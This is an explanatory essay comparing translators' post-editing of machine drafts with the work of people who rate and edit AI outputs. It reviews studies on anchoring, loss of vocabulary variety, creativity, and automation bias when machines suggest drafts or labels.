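# What translators' experience of correcting machine drafts suggests about the work of people who rate and edit AI outputs

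## The two kinds of work: correcting machine translations and giving feedback to AI models

Post-editing is correcting a machine-translated draft until it meets a required standard. Over the past decade, many professional translators have taken on this work alongside or instead of translating from scratch (with no machine draft). Machine translation is any translation that software produces, including translations by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

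AI companies pay people to rate, compare, label, edit and write the outputs of language models, and use the results to train or evaluate those models. Like translators who correct machine drafts, these AI feedback workers, or annotators, spend much of their day reading machine-written text and deciding what is wrong with it. Researchers have measured how translators' texts, effort, pay and working lives changed as their work shifted from translating to correcting. Which of these changes to expect in annotators depends partly on how alike the two jobs are.

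### From the blank page to the machine draft

Long before they had usable machine translation, translators worked with ready-made sentences from a translation memory, a database that pairs source sentences with their earlier translations. As *A short guide to post-editing* (Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra, 2021) explains, the software cuts a new text into segments, usually sentences, and compares each one with those in the database. If it finds the same sentence, or a similar one (a "fuzzy match"), it shows the old translation, and the translator keeps it, edits it or translates the sentence from scratch. For example, if a manufacturer reissues a manual and "Switch off the motor before cleaning" has become "Switch off the pump before cleaning", the translator changes one word. The first commercial system of this kind, Trados, came out in the 1990s.

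Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra explain that current translation software often inserts a machine draft automatically in every segment for which the translation memory holds no match, and that the user can set a threshold below which the machine draft also replaces a weak fuzzy match. Once the translator confirms the corrected segment, it joins the memory. Translators therefore post-edited in the same window, and with much the same keystrokes, as when they adapted older human translations, but machine translation now supplied some of the drafts, and more segments had one.

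The drafts also got better. Google put a free statistical system online in 2006 and switched to neural networks in 2016, which made the output more fluent. Large language models have since begun to supplement or replace those systems, according to Nimdzi Insights' *The 2026 Nimdzi 100* (2026), an annual market report on the language industry. Post-editing also has a commercial motive. When ISO (2017), the international standards body, introduced its post-editing standard, ISO 18587, it cited clients with very tight deadlines or reduced budgets.

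Machine translation has spread widely among professional translation businesses, though much less than popular and academic estimates suggested. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) cites figures from the European Language Industry Survey showing that more than 30% of these businesses used it in 2023, 40% in 2024 and above 50% in 2025. Much of the pressure to post-edit came from agencies. In a 2021 survey of 150 translators by the Hungarian agency Hunnect, which the paper also reports, 78% of those who had post-edited had done so on an agency's instructions, and 14% by their own choice.

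The amount of post-editing that individual translators do varies a good deal. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025, and more respondents agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting from translating from scratch to post-editing. In a British survey they cite, post-editing made up 23.5% of a translator's work on average. Almost two-thirds of the British respondents said it made up less than a quarter of their work, and close to one in five said more than half. Most of these translators, then, post-edit for part of the week, and relatively few have become full-time correctors.

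### Light and full post-editing

A client who orders post-editing has to say how good the result should be. ISO defines full post-editing as work that yields "a product comparable to a product obtained by human translation", and light post-editing as work that yields a "merely comprehensible text" without trying to meet that standard. ISO 18587 sets requirements only for full post-editing and covers light post-editing in an informative annex. The standard is being revised, and ATC, a British association of translation companies, reports that the revision keeps the two levels but puts more weight on what the customer needs.

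Translators cannot tell from definitions like these which words to change. Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra describe the guidelines that many agencies use, which come from TAUS, an industry organisation. At the light level, the post-editor makes sure that the meaning is right and that nothing is missing, added or offensive, and she applies basic spelling rules. She does not fix clumsy style or restructure sentences just to make them flow. At the full level, she also corrects grammar, punctuation, terminology and formatting. At both levels, she should use as much of the raw machine output as possible.

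A German medicine leaflet might say "Nehmen Sie die Tabletten nicht auf nüchternen Magen ein", and a machine might translate it as "Take in the tablets on an empty stomach." The draft omits "not", which reverses the advice, and uses the wrong verb, "take in". A light post-editor corrects only the first error and writes "Do not take in the tablets on an empty stomach". A full post-editor also cuts the "in". A real medicine leaflet would need full post-editing, but the sentence makes a short example. Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra consider leaving the second kind of error in place the hardest part of light post-editing for most professionals, who are trained to fix such errors and are used to doing so.

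Post-editing also differs from checking a colleague's translation. Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra note that machine drafts hardly ever contain typing errors but do contain errors of syntax and word choice that a human translator would almost never make. Some "adaptive" translation systems also learn from each correction while the translator is still working on the text, so a translator who uses one is already, in a small way, training a model.

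### How human feedback trains a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing. This makes it fluent but does not make it answer questions reliably. Developers therefore train it further with the help of people, in roughly this order.

People write example answers to a range of prompts (the questions or instructions users type), and the developers train the model to imitate those answers. Next, the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and annotators say which is better or score each one against a set of criteria. A preference label records which of two answers a person judged better. The developers use many of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Training adjusts the reward model until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers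 than rejected ones.

In the last stage, the first model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers in place of the annotators, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers skip the reward model and train the first model directly on the preference labels.

When an annotator rewrites a model's answer, the developers can use the new version as an example for the model to imitate. They can also pair it with the original and treat the new version as the better of the two.

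Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from an answer, so preference data serves as a proxy. The proxy is only as good as the judgments in it, so the conditions under which annotators make those judgments matter to other people as well as to the annotators.

AI systems now do much of this work. The final stage never needed people, and models now write example answers too. A model can also compare two answers against written principles and produce the preference label, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In mathematics and programming, software can often test whether an answer is correct, so developers can do without a preference label. Pre-annotation falls between full automation and unaided human judgment. A machine supplies a label or an error mark, and a person confirms or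 corrects it.

People still do AI data work in 2026, but Nimdzi Insights reports that requests are moving from cheap data gathering towards validation by experts, up to PhD level. It also reports that ordinary companies adapting models to their own field now buy this work alongside the AI laboratories. Less specialised work also continues. In August, Yang (2026) described in *An AI job boom?* how workers around the world still categorise, label, test and moderate text, images, audio and video for AI systems. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 long interviews with contractors for the annotation platform Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all of these contractors worked on language models, for instance by writing prompts or evaluating outputs.

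### Which task corresponds to which

"Annotation" and "translation" each cover several tasks, and a finding about one task may not apply to another. The table pairs annotation tasks with translation tasks by what the worker is given at the start.

| In translation | In AI feedback | What the worker starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | Writing an example answer | A source text or a prompt, and no draft |
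| Post-editing | Editing a model's answer | A machine draft to change |
| Marking errors in a translation | Rating an answer or comparing two | Machine output to judge and leave as it is |
| Reviewing machine-marked errors | Reviewing AI-suggested labels | Machine output and a machine's verdict on it |

The left-hand column uses the German leaflet as its example, and the right-hand column uses a hypothetical user's question about why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains.

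When there is no draft, the translator reads the German and writes "Do not take the tablets on an empty stomach." The annotator writes the answer the model should give, explaining that air pressure falls with height, so water boils at a lower temperature and the pasta cooks more slowly.

When a machine writes the first draft, the post-editor receives a sentence like "Take in the tablets on an empty stomach" to correct. The annotator receives an answer saying that water boils at a *higher* temperature in the mountains, followed by a paragraph about pasta in Italian life. She changes "higher" to "lower". Her instructions determine whether she also cuts the pasta paragraph, much as the client's choice of light or full post-editing determines whether the post-editor changes "take in".

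People who mark errors or rate answers don't change the text. An evaluator marks the missing "not" as a serious error of meaning and "take in" as a minor error of style. The annotator gives the pasta answer two points out of five, or compares it with a shorter, correct answer and records that the shorter one is better.

In the bottom row, the machine has also done some of the judging. Software has underlined only "take in"; the reviewer confirms that mark and has to notice unprompted that a "not" is missing. On the other side, a second model has suggested that the long pasta answer is better because it has more detail, and the annotator accepts or overturns the suggestion. Translators increasingly get this kind of help. According to Nimdzi Insights, most modern translation platforms now let users use AI to find linguistic problems and suggest improvements, and some have AI refine the machine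 draft before a person reviews it.

ISO distinguishes post-editing from translation by the number of texts involved. Post-editing involves three: the source, the machine output and the final version. Editing a model's answer also involves three, if one counts the prompt. But a German sentence determines what its English translation must mean, while a question about pasta can have many good answers and doesn't contain the facts needed to check them. This difference affects whether, and how far, findings about translators apply to annotators.

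### One labour market feeding the other

Several language companies now offer both kinds of work, selling AI data services under separate brands. They include RWS (TrainAI), Lilt (AI DataStudio) and Welo Global (Welo Data). Nimdzi Insights attributes their advantage partly to their large pools of freelancers and long experience with multilingual data. RWS's *Generative AI data services for model training and fine-tuning* lists writing prompts with matching answers, rating responses and editing responses among its services, which correspond to the first three rows of the table's right-hand column. DataForce, which also sells translation, offers response ranking and language model evaluation through a network that includes linguists, according to its entry on the Luxembourg site LetzData.

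At RWS, the same pool contains both groups. When it launched TrainAI, RWS advertised a community of more than 100,000 "annotators and linguists" who regularly do AI data work. RWS's *TrainAI launches AI data services* describes a project in which more than 200 subject experts worked over 32,000 hours in three months to prepare material for a client's language model. That is about 160 hours each, or about twelve hours a week if everyone worked throughout, which looks more like a side job than a full-time one.

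The market for AI data is also expected to grow faster than the language industry. Slator's *Data-for-Ai as a Growth Opportunity for Language Solutions Integrators* (2026) values the market for AI training and testing data at about $9.3 billion in 2026, growing 18% a year. That total includes datasets, software platforms and licences as well as labour. Nimdzi Insights expects the whole language industry, worth $72.6 billion in 2025, to grow by about 1% in 2026.

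Freelance Informer reported that more than half of the 260 linguists in a Slator survey had seen requests for their services fall over the previous year, and that one in five freelance translators and interpreters was looking for a new job. The same article lists data annotation for language models among the tasks in growing demand. RWS's *Five ways AI reshaped the translation industry in 2025* also reports rising demand for annotation and validation skills, though RWS has an interest in that being true.

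None of these figures shows how many translators now annotate. RWS's 100,000 combines the two groups, and a fall in translation requests does not show where the translators went. Annotators also come from other professions. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* profiles, among others, Bisma Farooq, a freelance journalist in India who turned to AI training and data annotation because her writing did not cover the bills.

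## Anchoring in edited text: how much of the machine draft survives

A translator who corrects a machine draft usually produces a text closer to that draft than anything she would have written on her own. This is largely intended, since a draft saves work only if the translator keeps some of it. Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on a later judgment beyond what the suggestion's quality justifies. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974, and translation researchers have since used the idea to explain how drafts affect translators.

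### Other reasons to keep a draft

Suppose a machine has translated a sentence in the German medicine leaflet as "Do not take the tablets on an empty stomach", and the post-editor leaves it alone. Without the draft, she would have written "Take the tablets with food." Several things could explain the difference. The draft may be good, in which case keeping it is justified acceptance. She may prefer her own wording but not enough to make the effort of retyping the sentence. Or she may have assumed that the machine was right and barely looked at the German. That would be automation bias, which means accepting a machine's suggestion without adequate checking because a machine made it.

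Or she may never have thought of "with food", because she had already read the draft's wording. Psychologists call this priming. People more easily use a word or sentence structure they have just encountered. Priming can lead to anchoring, but it does no harm when the primed wording is also the best one.

Researchers can't tell from the edited text alone which of these happened, so they compare it with translations of the same source that people made from scratch. If the edited versions resemble the machine's output more than the others do, the draft influenced them. Reviewers who don't know how each version was produced can then judge whether that influence made the text worse. If it did, justified acceptance can't fully explain the resemblance. Priming, automation bias and saved effort are harder to tell apart because they affect the text in similar ways. To separate them, researchers need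 records of time and typing, or an experiment that changes one condition at a time, such as whether people know that a machine wrote the draft.

Translations from scratch aren't a perfectly neutral baseline either, because the source text also influences the translator. In *Translation and Anchoring Bias*, Litwin (2025) collected 94 Polish students' translations of an English tourist text about Rhodes, which oddly says that among the ruins "one can determine the ruins" of a church. Although the students were free to adapt the text for tourists, 66 kept the ruins as something a visitor looks at, and only 28 rewrote the sentence so that the ruins emerge or catch the eye.

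Litwin treats the 66 as anchored. This is hard to accept, because keeping the source's phrasing is most of a translator's job and the study had no comparison group translating a better-phrased version of the sentence. The tests for a difference in wording between the two groups also fell just short of statistical significance. The study involved no machine draft, so we can learn little from it about post-editing, except that people translating from scratch still start from the source text.

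### Vocabulary and word order

Researchers use the word "post-editese" for measurable traits that distinguish post-edited texts from translations made from scratch. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) looked for such traits in three existing collections of translations, which together cover English to German, German to English, Spanish to German, English to French and Chinese to English.

His simplest measure was the type-token ratio, which shows how varied a text's vocabulary is:

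type-token ratio = number of different words ÷ total number of words

"The ruins stand opposite the palace" has six words, five of them different, so its ratio is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Longer texts repeat more words and score lower, so the ratios in the table below can be compared within a row but not within a column. The last two columns show how far the post-edited text and the raw machine output fell below the translation from scratch.

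| Texts | From scratch | Post-edited | Machine output |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, German to English | 0.26 | −2.05% | −2.94% |
| News, English to German | 0.27 | −1.81% | −3.62% |
| News, Spanish to German | 0.31 | −1.27% | −5.91% |
| Subtitles, English to German | 0.20 | −3.86% | −10.93% |
| Subtitles, English to French | 0.16 | −1.17% | −6.04% |
| News, Chinese to English | 0.14 | −4.76% | −6.96% |

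The order is the same in every row: translation from scratch is the most varied, raw machine output the least, and post-edited text lies in between. Only the difference for post-edited Spanish-to-German text is small enough to be chance. Toral explains the order by arguing that the systems favour the most frequent translations in their training data, and that post-editors restore some of the lost variety but not all of it, because the draft primes them. The differences are small, though. In the Chinese-to-English news, the largest drop is about seven fewer different words in every thousand.

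Word order followed a similar pattern. Toral labelled each word by part of speech and checked whether the resulting sequences looked more like the source language or the target language. In all six comparisons, post-edited texts leaned further towards the source language than translations from scratch did. In the first and last of the three collections, post-edited sentences also stayed closer to the length of the originals. The subtitles showed no such effect, and post-edited French subtitles were slightly further from the original length than those translated from scratch.

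Two of the three collections make poor comparisons, as Toral acknowledges. The texts in the first three rows were originally written in Czech. The human translators worked from the Czech, while the machines translated a German, English or Spanish translation of it, so the versions don't share a source, as the test requires. For the subtitles, professionals did the post-editing, but the translators were volunteers who may not have been professionals, so any difference could reflect skill.

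In the remaining row, Chinese-to-English news, professionals did both the translation from scratch and the post-editing, and the post-editors aimed at full quality. This row has the largest loss of variety in post-edited text of the six. However, the post-editors corrected output from Google Translate, while the figure for raw machine output comes from a better system. The row shows that post-edited text was less varied than translation from scratch, but we can't tell from it how much variety the editors restored.

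Other researchers have found little or no post-editese. Toral describes a 2017 study of English-to-Dutch news by Daems, De Clercq and Macken, in which neither translation students nor colleagues could pick out the post-edited texts. A computer program that used 55 linguistic features couldn't either. Castilho and colleagues found traces of post-editese in only one of two literary texts.

These results don't really contradict Toral's, because an average difference of 1% to 5% in vocabulary can be real across a thousand sentences and still be too small for most readers to notice in a single article. Any harm would build up over many such texts.

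### Correct but less varied

A post-edited text can lose variety without containing any extra errors. In *Current evidence of post-editese*, Farrell gave Italian translation students a short Wikipedia extract about Slovakia that contains "there are" four times. The machine translation system DeepL translated the phrase as "ci sono" three times and "vi sono" once, both correct Italian.

The 18 students who translated from scratch handled the phrase in 14 different ways, including "abbonda" (abounds) and "troviamo" (we find). The 20 who post-edited used seven. The post-editors departed from the machine's two solutions 11% of the time, against 43% for the translators. A reviewer who counts errors would find none in these sentences. The reviewer would notice the narrower range only by comparing the twenty texts, or by reading "ci sono" for the fourth time in a paragraph.

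How much repetition matters depends on the text. In a manual, using the same name for a part every time is useful, and Toral notes that variety and consistency are in tension in technical translation. Repetition does more harm in writing meant to hold a reader's interest.

Farrell also found that the effect had weakened. In a 2018 test with six translators and a Google Translate draft, counting "ci sono" always distinguished post-edited texts from the others. By 2023, with DeepL, the same kind of count was right only 70% to 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The newer system's more varied drafts probably explain much of the change.

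*Source or Target First?*, by Volkart, Girletti and colleagues, reports an experiment in which twenty students post-edited a news article on a platform that showed them either the source sentence or the machine's version first. The order made no difference to how many errors they corrected. But they made 5.1 optional changes (changes to things that weren't wrong) per hundred words when they saw the source first, compared with 4.3 when they saw the draft first. The gap is small, but it appears in optional changes, where one would expect priming to show.

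This helps explain how a draft can leave a clear trace in a translation and still improve it. For *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) hired 16 professional translators each for Arabic, French and German. Each translator worked on 27 English sentences from Wikipedia, translating some from scratch and others by correcting a 2012 Google Translate draft. The researchers then paid online workers to compare the translations in pairs without knowing how each was made.

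The raters preferred the post-edited versions in all three languages, though less clearly in German. These versions were also faster to produce and measurably closer to the machine draft. Under the definition used here, closeness to a draft isn't anchoring if the result is better. Most of what the translators kept in these sentences was presumably worth keeping.

The set-up somewhat favoured the drafts. The raters saw one sentence at a time, so they couldn't notice repetition across a text. The translators couldn't see the whole document or return to a sentence after submitting it, and a timer cut them off if they stopped typing for three minutes. People who translate from scratch do a good deal of their work by looking across the document, returning to earlier sentences and taking long pauses. Still, the experiment was much larger than most in this field, and even a machine draft from 2012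 was enough to produce the preference.

Preferences in other studies are mixed. Toral cites Fiederer and O'Brien's 2009 study of a software manual, in which judges rated the post-edited version higher for accuracy and the version translated from scratch higher for style. They chose the version from scratch as their favourite 63% of the time. In a 2015 study of library information for Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada, 49% of readers preferred one of two post-edited versions and 42% preferred the version from scratch.

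### A Vonnegut story in Catalan and Dutch

If machine drafts harm style and invention, the harm should be easiest to see in literature. *Creativity in translation* (Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, 2022) studied translations of Kurt Vonnegut's short story "2BR02B". Two professional literary translators worked into Catalan and two into Dutch. Each translated half the story from scratch and post-edited a machine draft of the other half. The drafts came from machine translation systems trained on novels.

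The researchers marked 185 places in the story that call for problem-solving, such as metaphors, puns and slang. One is the exclamation "Good gravy, no!", which the Dutch system rendered as "Mooie jus, nee!", a remark about nice gravy. Five professional literary translators then reviewed the versions without knowing which was which. At each of the 185 places they recorded whether the translation reproduced the original image or departed from it successfully, which counts as a creative shift. They also gave each error points for severity (one for a minor error, five for a major one, fifteen for a critical one) and awarded "kudos" for exceptionally good solutions. The score combines the two sides:

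creativity score = (creative shifts ÷ 185 − (error points − kudos) ÷ 2,548) × 100

The Catalan translation from scratch had 82 creative shifts, and 82 ÷ 185 is 0.443. It also had 31 error points and 5 kudos, and dividing the difference of 26 by the story's 2,548 words gives 0.010. Subtracting 0.010 from 0.443 and multiplying by 100 gives 43.

| Version | Creative shifts | Error points | Kudos | Score |
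|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan, from scratch | 82 | 31 | 5 | 43 |
| Catalan, post-edited | 65 | 66 | 3 | 33 |
| Catalan, machine output | 15 | 416 | 0 | −8 |
| Dutch, from scratch | 79 | 75 | 31 | 41 |
| Dutch, post-edited | 63 | 221 | 8 | 25 |
| Dutch, machine output | 26 | 528 | 1 | −7 |

The post-edited versions scored lower in both languages, but for partly different reasons. Both had fewer creative shifts, which lowered the score by about nine points in each language. In Catalan that accounts for nearly the whole gap. In Dutch, extra errors lowered the score by almost seven more points. The two Dutch translators had never post-edited before. They thought less of their draft than the Catalan translators did of theirs, but they changed less of it. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral suggest that the Dutch translators may have felt obliged to preserve the machine's text. If so, part of the Dutch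 result comes from a misunderstanding of the task, which a sentence of instructions might have corrected.

Saved effort doesn't explain much of the loss. The translators spent almost the same time on a paragraph whether they translated it from scratch (216 seconds on average) or post-edited it (220 seconds), although they pressed fewer than half as many keys when post-editing (91 against 194). The Catalan translators were somewhat faster with the draft and the Dutch ones slower. They don't seem to have rushed through the drafts. In interviews, the translators described something more like priming. One said "it's so easy to be fooled by a translation that is already there".

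This is the clearest evidence of anchoring in post-editing, since reviewers who didn't know about the drafts judged the translations made from them to be worse. But it comes from only four translators and one story. The reviewers often disagreed about which phrases were wrong, although all five rated the translation from scratch highest. The drafts were also poor. A post-editor who has to correct several hundred points' worth of errors may have little attention left for invention, and a better draft might constrain her less, or differently.

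Other experiments with literary texts found smaller effects or none. *The Impact of Post-editing and Machine Translation on Creativity and Reading Experience* (Guerberof Arenas and Toral, 2021) used a plainer story, about a stabbing in a shopping mall. The translation from scratch again scored higher for creativity. But when 88 Catalan readers each read one version, those given the post-edited text were about as engaged as those given the translation from scratch, and reported enjoying it very slightly more. The same article cites a 2020 experiment by Vieira and colleagues on literary translation into Chinese, in which five expert judges found no difference in creativity, though they hardly agreed with one another.

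A machine draft may help less experienced translators make fewer errors. *Does training in post-editing affect creativity?* describes eleven students who translated and post-edited literary texts. They were more creative when translating from scratch, as the professionals were, but made significantly fewer errors when post-editing. A plausible explanation is that a draft pulls everyone's work towards its quality, which helps translators who would have done worse without it and hurts those who would have done better.

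### Drafts from language models

Most of these experiments used systems that are now outdated. Large language models produce more fluent drafts, so some traits of older machine drafts may be fading. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) measured how literal translations from English into 54 languages and regional varieties were, using signs such as how closely the word order follows the English. Human translations were still less literal than those of all eight systems tested, six of which were language models, but the recent models had narrowed the gap considerably. The study used models with downloadable weights and at most 32 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial systems may be even closer to human translators.

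When asked to improve human translations, the language models were more inclined to leave literal passages alone and change idiomatic ones, whereas human editors tend to rework the literal passages. On platforms where an AI system refines the text before a person reviews it, the system could therefore remove some of a translation's human character before the reviewer sees it.

A machine draft may anchor its editors just as strongly when it is less literal. In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) had GPT-5.0 translate a British newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a plain instruction and once with a request for varied vocabulary and natural French sentences. They then gave each version to six master's students, chosen at random, to post-edit. Both groups had the same source text and the same task, so any differences between their edited texts had to come from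 the drafts or from the students themselves.

Editing hardly changed the gap in vocabulary variety between the two drafts. The type-token ratio was 0.506 for the plain draft and 0.534 for the varied one before editing, and averaged 0.503 and 0.530 afterward, even though the students made about 35 edits each to the plain draft and just over 20 to the varied one. On the main measure of sentence structure, however, the varied draft started 13% further from the English structure than the plain one, and after editing the difference was a statistically insignificant 3%. The students apparently reworked awkward sentences but kept most of the vocabulary they were given.

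With only twelve students and one editorial, the evidence is limited, and without a group translating from scratch, we can't tell which draft was closer to what the students would have written. But the result suggests that post-editing doesn't by itself impoverish a text, since the more varied draft led to more varied translations. The students who worked from that draft also missed more of its errors. Scourneau and De Faria Pires cite a 2025 study by Schumacher that did include translation from scratch. In that study, students' post-edited texts still had less varied vocabulary and followed the source's structure more closely than texts translated from scratch, while sentence length and the proportion of content words were about the same.

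### What survives when people edit AI prose

If annotators behave like post-editors, the AI answers they edit should keep more of the model's habits than answers they write themselves. They are most likely to remove clear mistakes and to leave habits that aren't wrong, such as favourite phrases, the order of points, and length. For example, an annotator who changes "higher" to "lower" in the answer about cooking pasta in the mountains corrects the fact but keeps the model's way of explaining it.

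*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) is the most detailed record of what editors do with AI-generated text. The researchers hired 18 writers with training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight in a paragraph of roughly 200 words. Three-quarters of the edits replaced one wording with another of similar length, 18% mainly cut text, and 8% mainly added it. Excluding deletions, an automatic measure of similarity classed 70% of the edits as keeping the original meaning, though the researchers call its cut-off point fuzzy.

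The writers mostly reworded the existing text, but they also left a good deal unchanged. Phrases built like "a mix of pride and" or "a sense of wonder and" were more common in the models' paragraphs than in the published human writing on which the researchers had based the tasks. The writers edited this pattern 54% of the time and otherwise left it alone. They were trained writers working from a list of seven typical faults of AI prose, with "cliché" at the top. Annotators without the training or the list would probably leave more.

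This fits the prediction but doesn't establish it. A full test would also have some writers respond to the same instructions without a draft, then count the phrases in both sets of texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied only writers who edited drafts. Some of the surviving phrases were no doubt fine, and a writer whose job is to polish a paragraph has good reason to keep its meaning. How much survives also depends on who is editing. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two about six.

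Smaller edits to AI text aren't necessarily a sign of anchoring. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which academics revised abstracts of scientific papers, some written by people and some by AI. When they didn't know which they had, they changed about 63 fewer characters, or around ten words, in the AI-written abstracts. In the analysis, this difference was mainly due to properties of the text, such as readability, and not to what the academics believed about AI. They seem to have changed less because they thought less needed changing. Automation bias is an unlikely explanation, because people can't defer to a machine when they don't know that one was involved.

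The phrases that editors leave in place matter more when the edited text becomes training data. Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend training on pairs of edited and original answers, and list the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models among those who had already tried using edits in preference data. They reason that an annotator who chooses between two unedited answers may be choosing between two sets of the same clichés. An edit at least gives the model an example of a better version. Labelling the edited answer as the better one also seems generally accurate. In their comparison, writers tended to rank paragraphs edited by other writers first, those edited by a language model second, and unedited ones last.

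Such a pair can teach a model only about the differences between its two halves, however. Reward models usually learn from preference labels through a formula like this one:

probability that the edited answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of edited answer − score of original))

Training raises this probability by widening the gap between the two scores. If "a mix of pride and" appears in both versions, it adds about the same amount to each score and largely cancels out. Training therefore steers the model away from the phrases the editor changed and has almost no effect on the ones she kept. If the developers instead use the edited answer as an example to imitate, the model also learns to produce the surviving phrases, as part of an answer that a human has approved.

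## Anchoring in ratings and labels: what happens when the machine judges first

An annotator who rates an answer, compares two answers or attaches a label produces only a number or a choice, not an edited text. With pre-annotation, she starts from a machine's judgment, which can anchor her much as a machine draft anchors a translator.

Anchoring is harder to detect in ratings and labels than in edited translations. Researchers can search an edited translation for phrases from the machine's draft, but a score of 75 out of 100 doesn't show whether a machine's suggestion influenced it. They can still compare people who saw the suggestion with people who didn't. But to learn whether the suggestion made people less accurate, they need the right answers, which nobody knows for many labels.

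### Translations with the errors already marked

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, hired 21 professional translators, all native speakers of German, to rate translations from English. In this kind of evaluation, a rater normally highlights each error, classes it as minor or major, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100. In this study, a program based on GPT-4 had already highlighted likely errors. The translators could delete, move or reclassify these marks and add their own. They then chose the score themselves, with no suggestion from the program.

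The material was 207 short segments, each with 13 German versions, 12 by machine translation systems and one by a person. The table compares the translators' ratings with ratings made without AI marks.

| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Mean score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Hidden damage marked | 56% | 71% |
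| Damaged version scored below the intact one | 86% | 76% |
| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |

Raters who started from the AI's marks recorded more than three times as many errors as those who started without them. The AI had marked 1.51 errors per segment, and the raters finished with slightly more. They saved only six seconds per segment. Zouhar and colleagues point out that the time per marked error fell by more than half, but this is mostly because there were so many more marks.

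The rows on damage come from a test of attention. In 12 of every 100 segments, the researchers deliberately spoiled part of the translation and left it unmarked, so a rater who merely confirmed the AI's marks would miss it. In their illustration, a sentence that should end "the meeting again yesterday" reads "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never."

Zouhar and colleagues conclude that automation bias was low, for several reasons. The raters with AI marks found the unmarked damage more often than those without. They alone decided the final scores. They made about as many edits at the end of the job as at the beginning, so they hadn't drifted into approving everything. They also accepted fewer of the AI's marks after it was visibly wrong, going from 84% in the document just before a damaged one to 73% in the document just after.

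The last reason is weak, because marks can influence a score without suggesting one. Zouhar and colleagues describe the marks as priming the raters, and count this as an advantage. The damage test is better evidence, but squirrels in a sentence about a meeting are easy to notice. A much harder test would be whether raters notice that "not" is missing from a fluent sentence in a medicine leaflet when the software has underlined only "take in".

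In the same test, raters who saw AI marks highlighted the damage more often but were less likely to score the damaged version below the intact one. Damaged versions averaged 52.6 in both groups. Intact versions averaged 79.5 without AI marks and 75.8 with them, so the marks narrowed the gap between intact and damaged translations.

The overall five-point drop in scores shows that the AI marks changed people's judgment, but the lower scores may be more accurate, since unaided raters may have missed real errors. There is some support for this in the segment-level scores, which matched a separate expert evaluation more closely when raters had AI marks than when they didn't. However, Zouhar and colleagues can't rule out that GPT-4 had seen the data from that evaluation during training.

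For many purposes the drop wouldn't matter, because if every system loses five points, the best one still comes first. It is more serious if one system's score doesn't drop, and there was a sign of this. The GPT-4-based program ranked a translation system built on GPT-4 first, and so did the people who worked from its marks. Zouhar and colleagues see this as a bias towards systems built on the same model, and suggest using two different models to make the marks.

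### Labels that depend on interpretation

Two professional translators will usually agree that a missing "not" is an error, but people who label conversations have less to guide their judgments. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from group conversations. In the main experiment, the conversations were about health and vaccination in New York, and the 20 possible labels included "Not wanting to get the virus" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

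One group worked without suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three formats: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, or labels already highlighted on the form. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format. Highlighting especially increased unanimity. All five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when unaided, and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

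Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels as an answer key for GPT-4. They calculated its F1, a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's labels that appear in the answer key, recall is the share of the answer key's labels that the model found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against the labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against those from workers who had seen its suggestions as a list, although GPT-4's labels were the same both times. When the researchers repeated this with suggestions from Llama, another language model, Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

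The suggestions would also have changed what a reader learned about New Yorkers. The unaided majority applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, while people who had seen GPT-4's list applied it to 19. A health official could reasonably plan a different campaign based on the higher count.

Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for unaided workers. But they also had to say how helpful the suggestions were for each excerpt, so it isn't clear whether the suggestions themselves slowed them down. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, although they failed the built-in comprehension questions about as often as everyone else.

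It is unclear how much of this is anchoring, because there was no independent answer key. The unaided workers agreed with one another only weakly to moderately, so their majority label was an unreliable standard. Some of GPT-4's labels may have been good ones that people accepted once they saw them. Even so, the rise in F1 is misleading, because a developer who tests a model on labels it helped choose will overestimate how often people would independently agree with it.

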